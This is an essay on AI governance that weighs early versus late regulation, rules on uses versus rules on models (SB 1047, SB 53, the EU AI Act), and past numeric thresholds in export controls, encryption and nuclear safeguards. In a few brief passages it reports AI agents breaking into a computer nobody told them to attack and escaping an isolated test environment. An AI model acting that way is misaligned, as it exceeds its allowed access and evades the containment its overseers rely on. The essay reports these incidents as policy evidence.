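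Bommasani and colleagues cite internet security as a warning. The internet's designers wrote its basic protocols for a small community of people who trusted one another, although a 1976 article had already reported 339 cases of computer crime from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the internet, but it copied itself out of control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. Morris was convicted under a 1986 law, but the underlying weaknesses remained. By the time the internet was a commercial network with many owners, nobody could easily rebuild its foundations.

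The internet's history is good evidence that early design choices last, but weaker evidence for early legislation. The government was paying for the internet when engineers made those choices and already had the power to demand better security, but it lacked a strong enough reason to do so. The open design that made the internet less secure also made it easy for new networks to join, so a more secure internet might have grown more slowly.

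Section 230 has lasted for a different reason. Congress could repeal it at any time, but large companies and their investors now have a great deal to lose from repeal. The $2.2 trillion estimate that Thierer uses to defend Section 230 also shows how hard the law has become to change.

Congress passed Section 230 when the web was only a few years old, and hardly anyone expected it to matter much. The government thus made an early choice to protect companies rather than simply waiting, and that choice proved as durable as any early restriction could have been.

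### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that a government can easily change the course of a new technology but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. The International AI Safety Report, which Bommasani and colleagues quote, describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI. Early rules may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for proof may leave society unprepared.

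A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let c be the cost of an early rule, p the probability that the technology causes serious harm, h the part of that harm that later action could not undo, and e the share of h that the early rule would prevent. Acting early is worthwhile if

p × e × h > c

Suppose a rule costs $1 billion, the chance of serious harm is 10%, and the irreversible part of the harm would be $20 billion. If the rule would prevent half of that part, its expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.5 × $20 billion = $1 billion, which equals its cost. If the irreversible harm were $200 billion, the expected benefit of acting early would be ten times the cost. But if legislators misjudged the danger, as they did with children online in 1996, the rule might prevent almost none of the harm, and it would be a waste even if the harm were large.

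Cruz and Thierer emphasise the cost of regulation, while Hundt and the California report emphasise the harm that becomes entrenched. The history of the internet offers some evidence about both, but that evidence applies only to the internet.

Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct, since early decisions will often be wrong. By that standard, writing 10^26 into a statute was a poor choice, because only the legislature can change it. The reporting duties in SB 53 are easier to defend, and *Trust but Verify* presents them as a way to ease the evidence dilemma. Gathering information first lowers c, and it should raise e for later rules if the information reaches the government.

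### How AI differs from the internet

People disagree about the lesson of the 1990s, and AI also differs from the internet in ways that affect how soon a government should act.

| | Internet in the 1990s | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls it | Thousands of separate networks and access companies | A few developers, plus anyone who downloads an open model |
| What it does | Carries what people send | Produces its own answers and can act on other systems |
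| Testing | Nobody could test the whole network in isolation | A developer can test a model before release |
| Speed | Traffic roughly doubled each year | The compute needed for a given ability falls at least threefold a year |

The small number of leading developers makes early rules more practical. An agency can inspect five companies much more easily than 5,000, and each developer can change a model on its own servers without anyone else's cooperation. Open models are an exception, because once a developer has published a model's weights, their spread is at least as hard to reverse as the internet's early design was.

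The second difference matters most for liability. Section 230 makes sense for a company that passes on other people's messages, because the person who wrote a libellous post can still be sued. When an AI agent breaks into a computer that nobody told it to attack, there may be nobody comparable to sue. Morris's program also did things that its author never intended, but it could only repeat a few fixed methods of attack, while OpenAI's agents found new flaws and coordinated with one another.

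Bommasani and colleagues mention two differences between AI and the internet. Developers can test AI in isolation, and they have more control over its release. Both should make it easier to find dangers early, which would make the Collingridge dilemma less severe. But in the Hugging Face break-in, the agents escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated, so this advantage has limits.

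Fast progress gives a government less time to wait for evidence, but makes detailed rules go out of date sooner. The FCC finished the work that the 1996 act required in about 15 months, which Hundt describes as two or three years faster than the industry expected. A similar length of time after Newsom signed SB 53, its threshold no longer covered some frontier models.

The internet boom is also a reason to be careful with claims about how fast a technology is advancing. In the late 1990s, many investors believed that internet traffic was doubling every three to six months, or growing four- to sixteenfold a year. According to Hundt, it was actually doubling about every 12 months. Companies built far more capacity than they could sell, and the stock market crashed in 2000. Estimates of AI progress vary even more widely, so a government that based its timetable for regulation on the fastest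 estimate could make a similar mistake.

### Will AI spread slowly?

Governments will have time to learn if AI takes decades to change the economy, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can control, and that it will affect society through the same slow process as earlier inventions. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant.

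They divide that process into several stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products, people decide to use those products, and the technology gradually spreads through the economy. Each stage has its own maximum speed, so a sudden improvement in models doesn't cause an equally sudden change in society.

Electricity is the classic example. American cities had central power stations in the 1880s, but factories did not gain much from electric motors until the 1920s. At first, many owners replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

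Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) have since updated the argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but still think people and organisations will set the pace of change. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, although their first tests suggest that agents cannot yet do open-ended research. Expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote.

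Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to reduce uncertainty and to make society more resilient to accidents and attacks, whichever model is involved. They warn that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. It calls for urgent work on governance and alignment because superintelligent AI could bring far greater changes than earlier technologies did. This objection depends on a forecast about superintelligence that Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

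Evidence about adoption is more useful. Electricity needed new wires and the internet needed new connections, but AI reaches people through phones and computers they already own. If Pendleton and colleagues are right, AI is also moving quickly into critical infrastructure, where operators have strong reasons to be cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that access to a tool is different from reorganising work around it. The economic benefits do require that reorganisation, but an operator can become dependent on a system well before it learns to use it effectively.

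A more serious problem for their argument is that some harms do not require wide adoption. In 1988, Morris caused chaos with just one program on a small network. The Hugging Face break-in involved a prototype that OpenAI had never released. A criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out, even if most companies take ten years to adopt it. Slow diffusion is therefore a good reason to be patient about rules for jobs, schools and hospitals, where harm grows with use, but little reassurance about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

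Resilience, which Kapoor and colleagues emphasise, partly addresses this point. Software companies can fix flaws and laboratories can screen DNA orders without waiting to see which model an attacker will use. But these defences take time to build, and governments need to know what new models can do to choose the right ones. Early testing and reporting would help with both.

### What the comparison can settle

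The internet's history gives good reason to expect early choices to last, whether they are exemptions or restrictions. Thierer wants new communications rules to expire unless the government renews them, and supports an old proposal for a five-year limit. The same reasoning supports a time limit on any protection that Congress gives AI companies. The draft Great American AI Act sets a similar limit by ending its override of state laws after three years.

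The comparison cannot show how the internet would have developed if the United States had adopted stricter rules in the 1990s, such as a privacy law or a narrower Section 230, because there is no second case to observe. It also cannot show how long governments have before AI becomes too entrenched to change.

The choice of comparison is open to dispute. Hundt points out that Congress created a railway regulator in 1887, long after the first railways, and the FCC in the 1930s, after radio's boom and crash. It created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, a year after the first atomic bombs. Congress moved fastest where the danger was already plain. Anyone who compares AI with the internet therefore assumes that AI's worst harms will be gradual and mostly repairable. Testing that assumption requires evidence about AI itself, such as trials of what people can do with a model that they could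 not do with the internet alone.

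## Should the law regulate AI models or the uses made of them?

Critics of compute thresholds also use the comparison with the internet to argue that governments should regulate what people do with a general-purpose technology rather than the technology itself. California's legislature took the opposite approach in 2024 when it passed SB 1047, a bill to regulate large AI models. Governor Newsom vetoed it, partly for the reasons these critics give.

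### The argument for regulating uses

The argument for regulating uses is that a foundational technology has many of them, and only some cause harm. Whoever chooses a use knows its purpose and is usually best placed to prevent the harm. On this view, the law should govern the harmful uses, because a threshold on training compute burdens the whole technology and raises the cost of the harmless uses too.

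The best-known version of the argument for regulating uses comes from Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI investor. In the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, prepared for a US Senate forum, Ng compares AI to the electric motor, which can drive a blender or a car. Ng concedes that a 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could power an armed drone or the machinery in a bioweapons laboratory. Governments therefore regulate weapons and medical devices rather than motors. Ng thinks training compute measures risk as poorly as horsepower does, and would base duties on the application and the number of people it reaches.

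Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, makes the same argument about the internet. The law applied to browsers and websites, but legislators did not regulate the underlying protocols, which are the technical rules computers follow to exchange data, web pages and email. Perault works for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and would gain from lighter rules on developers.

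"Regulating uses" can mean writing special rules for uses of AI or relying on laws about conduct that apply whatever tool a person uses. The policy analyst Dean Ball draws this distinction in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*. The EU's AI Act contains rules of the first kind. For example, it bans most software that infers people's emotions at work or school, but it doesn't prohibit a teacher from guessing a pupil's mood. Ball opposes such rules and prefers to rely on existing laws against fraud, theft and murder, updated where necessary. Perault mostly favors relying on existing laws too.

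Special rules for uses of AI can be more burdensome than rules for models, because far more people use AI than develop it. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) cite a Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments whenever AI materially affected someone's access to jobs, loans or other services. They think it could have applied to an employer that merely advertised a job on social media, since an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. If a million businesses each spent $1,000 on such paperwork, the total would be $1 billion, ten times what five developers would spend if each put $20 million into safety.

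### Motors, protocols and bandwidth

Ng is right that you can't tell a motor's purpose from its size. But a motor supplies only power, whereas a capable model can supply some of the expertise needed to build a weapon. A motor's manufacturer also loses control of it once it is sold, while a developer that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests and close accounts.

| | Electric motor | Internet protocol | Model on the developer's servers | Published model |
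|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the maker monitor its use? | No | No | Largely | No |
| Can the maker cut off a user? | No | No | Yes | No |
| Can it supply expertise? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can it pursue a task in ways nobody requested? | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The comparison with motors also leaves out defects. If a motor catches fire in normal use, its manufacturer may be liable whether the motor was in a blender or a car. An AI agent that attacks a computer without being told to is more like that faulty motor than a working motor that somebody put in a bomb.

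Another weakness of the internet version is that Section 230 often protected the websites closest to the harm from liability. Copying the internet's legal history would therefore not produce the system that Perault recommends.

A related claim is that regulating AI by training FLOP is like regulating the internet by bandwidth. Both measure a general-purpose resource that gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold soon covers ordinary users. But bandwidth is a rate, like FLOP/s, whereas training compute is the total computation a developer performs before anyone uses the model.

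Training compute also differs from bandwidth in that more of it usually makes a model more capable. A fraudulent email of 10 kilobytes takes about 1.4 seconds to send over a 56-kilobit dial-up line and less than a ten-thousandth of a second over a gigabit line, but the faster line doesn't make the email more convincing. Heim and Koessler can defend compute as a first filter because of its link to capability. No similar argument exists for bandwidth, except perhaps for attacks that work by flooding a website with traffic.

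### California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered fine-tuned versions of these models if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of the 10^26 threshold, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), so the bill was aimed at the next generation of models.

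The bill defined "critical harm" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks or from crimes that a model commits with limited human oversight. Comparably grave harms also counted. Developers would have had four main sets of duties:

- Before training, they had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that included tests for critical harm.
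- Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, they had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent it.
- They could not release or use it in these ways if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
- They had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

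The Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and up to 30% for later violations. A 10^26-operation run costs about $125 million at the rental price used earlier, so the maximum penalties would have been about $12.5 million and $37.5 million. Courts could also award damages.

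The bill required operators of large computing clusters to check the identity of customers who used enough compute to train a covered model. It did regulate by bandwidth in a narrow sense, because it defined a cluster partly by a network speed of over 100 gigabits per second. A slower network would make it hard for thousands of chips to train one model together.

The cost test would soon have mattered more than the compute threshold. If the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, the price of a 10^26-operation run would fall from $125 million to the test's $100 million limit in about eight months. A state agency would have updated the compute threshold each year from 2027, but it could not have changed the cost test. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would have achieved little, since a run of that size costs about $12.5 million, well below the limit. The committee's staff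 recognised that legislators might have to change the cost test if cheaper models proved dangerous.

The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, objected that the bill "regulates AI technology as opposed to its high-risk applications". It also feared that developers would be liable for failing to foresee what other people did. The bill's critics also included Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up investor Y Combinator, Ng, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist (Fortune, 2024). Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2024), argued that nobody could guarantee that a model would be used harmlessly, any more than they could for a web browser or a calculator.

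Support for the bill did not follow party lines. Fortune (2024) reports that the Democrat Nancy Pelosi opposed it, as did Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who supported Donald Trump. Elon Musk and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported the bill.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) questioned whether the state should set a threshold based on a model's cost and number of computations or evaluate a system's "actual risks". He warned that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for applying strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system, while ignoring whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

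Newsom was right that small models can be dangerous, but this is a reason to cover more models. Measuring actual risk without any filter would require testing every new model. Transformer argues that this would mean thousands of tests on models that foreseeably pose no risk, at a price only the largest companies could afford. Other filters have problems too. For example, a filter based on the number of users could not be applied until after a model's release.

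The point about high-risk settings is more persuasive for some harms than for others. A bank's lending software deserves scrutiny because of the decisions it makes. But the bill addressed weapons, cyberattacks and models acting on their own, and a criminal can plan an attack through an ordinary chat account, outside a high-risk setting.

The complaint about basic functions is partly fair. Mark Lemley, a law professor, similarly says in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that the same safeguards seem excessive for an AI designed to write poetry. Few developers would spend $100 million on a model that only wrote poems, but a general model that people mostly used for poems would still have needed the tests and audits because of its size. But its users would have had no duties, and its developer could have released it unless it posed an unreasonable risk.

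Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations without the cost test. The duties changed much more than the threshold, so his objection to measuring compute was evidently not decisive. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* calls SB 1047 heavy-handed but praises SB 53 for relying on disclosure and incident reports rather than rigid technical requirements.

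### Harms that rules on use can miss

Some harms occur before a model has any customers. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that dangerous tendencies may appear during training, and that a developer might use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets or to help build its successor. The Hugging Face break-in involved a prototype that was being tested and had no outside users. A law could define testing and internal work as uses, but the developer would then be the user, so the law would still put duties on developers.

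Some sceptics of regulating AI models still see a case for rules on how developers use them internally. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, prefers to apply existing laws to AI applications, but considers it practical in principle to require developers to evaluate a model before using it to create the next one. Lorica asks who would set the standard and decide whether a model had met it. SB 1047 left much of this to the developer, subject to a yearly audit.

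Once a model's weights are published or stolen, nobody can monitor how people use the model. Mowshowitz argues in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that a government that allows unsafe development and then restricts uses cannot enforce those restrictions on users, let alone on the AI systems themselves. The claim about users is too strong, since the police do catch people who commit fraud with AI. But the threat of punishment does little to deter an attacker who is abroad or expects to die, and it does not compensate the victims. Someone with $100,000 who causes $500 million in damage can repay only 0.02% of it.

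Many companies that use AI also cannot test or repair the model they depend on. A clinic can check whether its AI assistant books the right appointments, but it has no practical way to tell whether the model will deceive people in rare circumstances. It cannot retrain the model either, if the model runs on someone else's servers. Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore argue that rules on use are badly suited to such faults, which arise in training and may endanger the users themselves.

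Other laws regulate both makers and users. Aviation authorities approve aircraft designs and license pilots. Medicines need approval before sale, and many also need a doctor's prescription. Carmakers must meet safety standards and recall defective cars, while drivers need licences and must obey speed limits. A speeding driver's responsibility for a crash doesn't excuse a carmaker whose brakes failed.

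These examples show that a government can regulate both makers and users, but not that duties on AI models would work equally well. Engineers know a great deal about how an airliner can fail, and it has one main purpose, whereas a general-purpose model has many uses and its possible failures are less well understood. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that developing a medicine is slow and the process changes little from year to year, unlike AI development. They conclude that regulators should focus on the company as a whole, including how it guards its research secrets, rather than approve models one at a time.

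### What a developer can foresee

Developers reply that they cannot predict everything people will do with a model. In an essay for TIME, Ng writes that making a motor manufacturer liable for bombs built with its motors would put it "in an impossible situation". An article in Fortune (2026) also argues that testing for approval before release cannot cover tools that do not yet exist. It recommends continuous evaluation while people use the system.

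These are good arguments against requiring a guarantee of safety, but the final version of SB 1047 required only reasonable care. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could compare its precautions with those of companies with similarly powerful models. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Ng's complaint that the requirements were ambiguous is harder to answer, because the industry had no settled standard for how much testing was enough.

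A developer can also anticipate a type of harm without knowing the details. For example, it can test whether its model finds software flaws without knowing which company a criminal will attack. Legislators who regulate uses need even more foresight, because they have to decide in advance which uses are dangerous. In testimony recorded by openparliament.ca, a witness speaking specifically about extreme risks told a Canadian committee that nobody could count the uses of a system like ChatGPT, and that regulating each one would be a losing game of "whac-a-mole". Laws on conduct avoid the need to identify dangerous uses in advance, but they mostly take effect after the harm.

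### Openly released models

Duties on developers are hardest to meet for those that publish their models' weights, because they can't correct a safeguard after release as a company running its own service can. SB 1047 required developers to test for the risks of later modification, including fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. For a published model, this means considering what anyone who downloads it might modify it to do.

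The Chamber of Commerce warned that early versions of the bill would make developers build in a shutdown capability and hold them responsible for uses they could not control. Legislators responded by limiting the shutdown requirement to models and copies that the developer controls.

They dealt less clearly with fine-tuning. In the June 2024 version, the original developer stayed responsible for an altered copy until someone else had used 3 × 10^25 operations to modify it. The committee's staff doubted that this was workable, because a model's behaviour can begin to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens. GPT-4 was reportedly trained on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. The final bill's definition of a derivative seems to include fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, but developers would still have had to consider cheaper modifications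 in their tests.

Ng argues that the cost of compliance would discourage open release, which lets academics study advanced models and helps smaller companies compete. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote in Fortune (2024) that AI policy must support open-source development. ICLE (2024), a law and economics think tank, warned of unintended consequences for open models when the US government considered rules for them.

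SB 1047 would initially have affected few open developers, if any. Even Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models of 2024, was well below both the compute and cost thresholds. The bill's effect on larger open models is unknown because it never came into force. It might have stopped some harmless releases, but a law would have to stop some releases to prevent dangerous ones.

### Laws that combine the two

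The EU's AI Act regulates both models and uses. It bans some uses and sets requirements for others it considers high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. It also puts duties on the developers of general-purpose models, with heavier duties for models above its compute threshold. If a company builds a diagnostic tool on a general-purpose model and sells it to a hospital, the company must make sure the tool is accurate, the hospital must use it properly, and the model's developer must give the company the technical information it needs.

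This arrangement puts duties on the people able to carry them out, but it creates more rules and more boundaries to argue about. For example, developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents, and lawyers disagree about what this duty covers. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

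In the United States, the argument is now partly about which government should regulate what. A White House framework from March 2026 would stop states from regulating AI development or punishing developers for other people's crimes, according to Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework*. Two drafts in Congress would regulate more than the uses of AI. The draft Great American AI Act would let states keep only their rules on the use of AI but would create federal duties for the leading developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A Senate draft goes further by imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

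### Which disagreements are about facts?

Evidence could settle part of this dispute. Researchers can measure how often developers' pre-release tests find dangerous abilities, how easily users can remove safeguards, and whether companies that buy AI can detect its faults. They could also study whether legal duties reduce the number of open models. If pre-release tests rarely found anything useful, the case for requiring them would be much weaker.

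Who should pay for the remaining harm is a separate question. Suppose a free, open model is worth $1 billion to its users and $50 million to its developer, but causes $200 million in expected harm to other people. Society gains from its release. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would lose $150 million by releasing the model, so it would keep the model private. If it owed nothing, it would profit from the release even if the expected harm were $2 billion.

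Negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, offers a compromise. In a separate article, Ramakrishnan defends it with reservations and notes that it already applies to AI developers. Suppose $5 million of testing and safeguards would halve the harm in the example, and a court would consider this reasonable care. The developer would then have good reason to take these precautions, because it would keep $45 million and owe no damages, whereas it could owe $200 million if it skipped them.

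People who had no say in the release would still bear the other $100 million of harm, unless they could recover the money from whoever misused the model. Legislators could make the developer pay for that too, but the developer would then lose $55 million by releasing the model. A company that sells access to its model could raise prices to cover the cost, but one that gives its model away could not.

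## What happened when other technologies were regulated by a number?

Governments used numerical limits to regulate other technologies long before they passed laws based on training compute. In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of computers above a certain speed and of encryption software with keys above a certain length. International nuclear inspectors plan their work around 8 kilograms of plutonium, and the EU puts extra duties on online services with at least 45 million monthly users. The computer and encryption limits went out of date within a few years, while the plutonium figure has stayed the same since the late 1970s.

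### Fast computers

Armed forces use fast computers to design weapons, simulate nuclear explosions and manage battles, so the US government required companies to get a licence before exporting fast computers to countries like China, Russia and India. It measured a computer's power in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Like FLOP/s, this is a measure of speed, whereas training compute is a total. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the congressional auditors now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), notes that a higher score means greater raw speed but doesn't show how well a machine will run a particular program.

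The limit was easy to apply at first because the world had only a few supercomputers and American companies made almost all of them. The government then had to raise it repeatedly, as McLoughlin and Fergusson recount in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006). From 1996 onward, the figures below are for the group of countries that included China, Russia and India.

| Announced | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
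|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| July 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military ones |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit for civilian buyers rose 27-fold between January 1996 and January 2002, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Ordinary computers improved so fast that each limit soon applied to mass-market machines. In August 2000, the industry expected computers with eight processors and a score of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months. The government set the new limit just above that, at 28,000, because officials thought nobody could control the sale of mass-market machines. By 2004, most new desktop computers scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, 30 to 60 times the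 1992 limit.

The limit therefore depended on what was on the market rather than on the danger. A 1997 law required the President to report to Congress every military use that a higher limit would make possible and how those uses would affect national security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the President's report of August 2000 covered only 22 of the 172 known military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Forty-seven of the 172 ran on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, which civilian buyers could now get without a licence. GAO also complained that the government justified higher limits by calling computers "widely available" and "uncontrollable", although no law or regulation defined either term.

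But a limit based on military need would have been hard to set. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat a story that engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, on a supercomputer of 958 MTOPS. A limit low enough to prevent that would have covered every ordinary desktop by 2004. Computing power alone was also not enough for some of the most worrying uses, such as simulating nuclear explosions, which also requires data from real tests that few countries have.

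Clusters of cheap computers weakened the measure further. The licence rules applied to individual machines, but a buyer could link many uncontrolled ones. By 1999, engineers had built clusters from readily available parts that scored up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the government set in 2000. A research centre in India also had a cluster. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security", and Newsom feared SB 1047 would create the same false sense. GAO concluded that the whole system was ineffective.

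Clusters were imperfect substitutes for supercomputers. Officials at the Los Alamos National Laboratory said the clusters were harder to run than to build because, without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. The controls still slowed determined buyers, but by less each year.

In 2006, the US replaced MTOPS with weighted teraflops (WT), a measure it had agreed on with 39 other countries. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), MTOPS did not properly distinguish specialised supercomputers from collections of ordinary chips. It also counted operations on short numbers, which could overstate a machine's value for scientific work by a factor of two. WT counts only floating-point operations on numbers of at least 64 bits. It multiplies a computer's peak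 speed by 0.9 if the computer uses vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 if it doesn't.

The new limit was 0.75 WT. A vector machine therefore needed a licence above 0.75/0.9 ≈ 0.83 teraFLOP/s, and other machines only above 0.75/0.3 = 2.5 teraFLOP/s. The government chose this level partly because China already had powerful clusters of ordinary computers. It kept control of the specialised machines and largely stopped controlling the rest. Officials also found that they had repeatedly forgotten to update a related limit of 500 MTOPS elsewhere in the regulations.

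It is hard to tell how much the controls achieved. McLoughlin and Fergusson take the poor state of Soviet-bloc technology at the end of the Cold War as a sign that the earlier controls had worked. Central planning must also have contributed. Later controls did not always work. Russia reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory by evading the licence rules, and a Chinese military institute acquired a Sun Microsystems machine through a distributor in Hong Kong. By January 2002, American officials had a backlog of about 700 inspections of exported computers, some of which were no longer fast enough to need a licence.

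### Encryption keys

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the number an attacker may have to try. In the early 1990s, American companies could readily export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion keys. The government limited key length because it wanted its intelligence agencies to be able to read foreign messages. From 1997, it also allowed exports of 56-bit products, which have 65,536 times as many possible keys, if the company promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover the keys.

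Key length is a much better measure of its target than MTOPS was. If an encryption method has no other weakness, key length determines how much work it takes to break a message. But the 40-bit limit depended on the assumption that the National Security Agency could break a key of that length while criminals and business rivals could not.

Public demonstrations showed this assumption was wrong. In January 1997, Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 workstations. Later that year, volunteers who pooled their computers over the internet found a 56-bit key in less than five months. In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found another in 56 hours with a machine it built for less than $250,000.

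That machine could test about 90 billion keys a second. At that rate, trying every 40-bit key would take 12 seconds, every 56-bit key about nine days, and every 128-bit key about 10^20 years. The limit made American products much less secure without making them much cheaper or easier to use.

The government relaxed the rules soon afterwards. At the end of 1998, it let companies export 56-bit products worldwide and stronger ones to banks, medical organisations and some other users, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000). In January 2000, it allowed exports of any key length, after a technical review, to any non-government buyer outside seven countries that the US considered sponsors of terrorism.

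Key length still affected what companies had to report to the government. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Implements Updated Encryption Export Policy* (2000) explains that mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits no longer needed any licence after the review, while companies had to report some exports of stronger products. Key length no longer determined what companies could sell to most buyers. Its use in reporting rules is closer to the role Heim and Koessler propose for training compute.

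The new rules also let people publish encryption source code without review, as long as they sent the government a copy or the web address. Officials had little choice, since they could not recall code that people had already copied. Regulators face the same difficulty with openly released AI models.

### Plutonium and uranium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. It plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", which it defines as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". The figure allows for losses during processing. It is a guide for inspectors rather than a limit on how much material a country may own.

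| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed to make bomb components |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 months from used reactor fuel |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 months from used reactor fuel |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These times assume that the country has already built its facilities and tested the other parts of the bomb. Inspectors aim to notice the loss of a significant quantity soon enough for other countries to respond. Cochran (2005) points out in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that the goal for detecting a loss of unused plutonium was one month, longer than the 7–10 days a country might need to turn the metal into components.

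This number measures the hazard much more directly than the others, because nobody can build a nuclear weapon without enough plutonium or enriched uranium. It also goes out of date very slowly. Ordinary commerce has no effect on how much plutonium a bomb needs, and better engineering can reduce the amount only so far. By estimates that Cochran cites, a 20-kiloton bomb takes about 6 kg of weapon-grade plutonium if its designers have little technical skill and about 3 kg if they have a great deal, a difference of a factor of two. By most estimates, better training methods cut the compute needed for a given AI ability by more than half every year.

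But a stable number can also be wrong from the start. An IAEA advisory group proposed the values in 1977 as provisional guidelines, and critics have long considered them too high. In 1994, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, asked the IAEA to cut the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth of their size, which would have lowered the plutonium value to 1 kg. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary.

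The IAEA has financial and political reasons to keep its figure at 8 kg. Moore (2025) estimates in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that lowering it to 4 kg would require about twice as many inspections. The agency is chronically short of money, so any change would start a political fight among its members. The European Commission's small AI unit would face a similar problem if the EU lowered its compute threshold.

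Measurement is difficult even when the quantity is physical and inspectors know exactly what to measure. A small reprocessing plant that handles 80 tonnes of used fuel a year separates about 800 kg of plutonium. According to Cochran, 0.5–1% of the material processed at such plants typically goes unaccounted for. Here that is 4–8 kg a year, or up to one "significant quantity", a bomb's worth of material. A plant ten times larger could have 40–80 kg unaccounted for each year.

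### Users of online platforms

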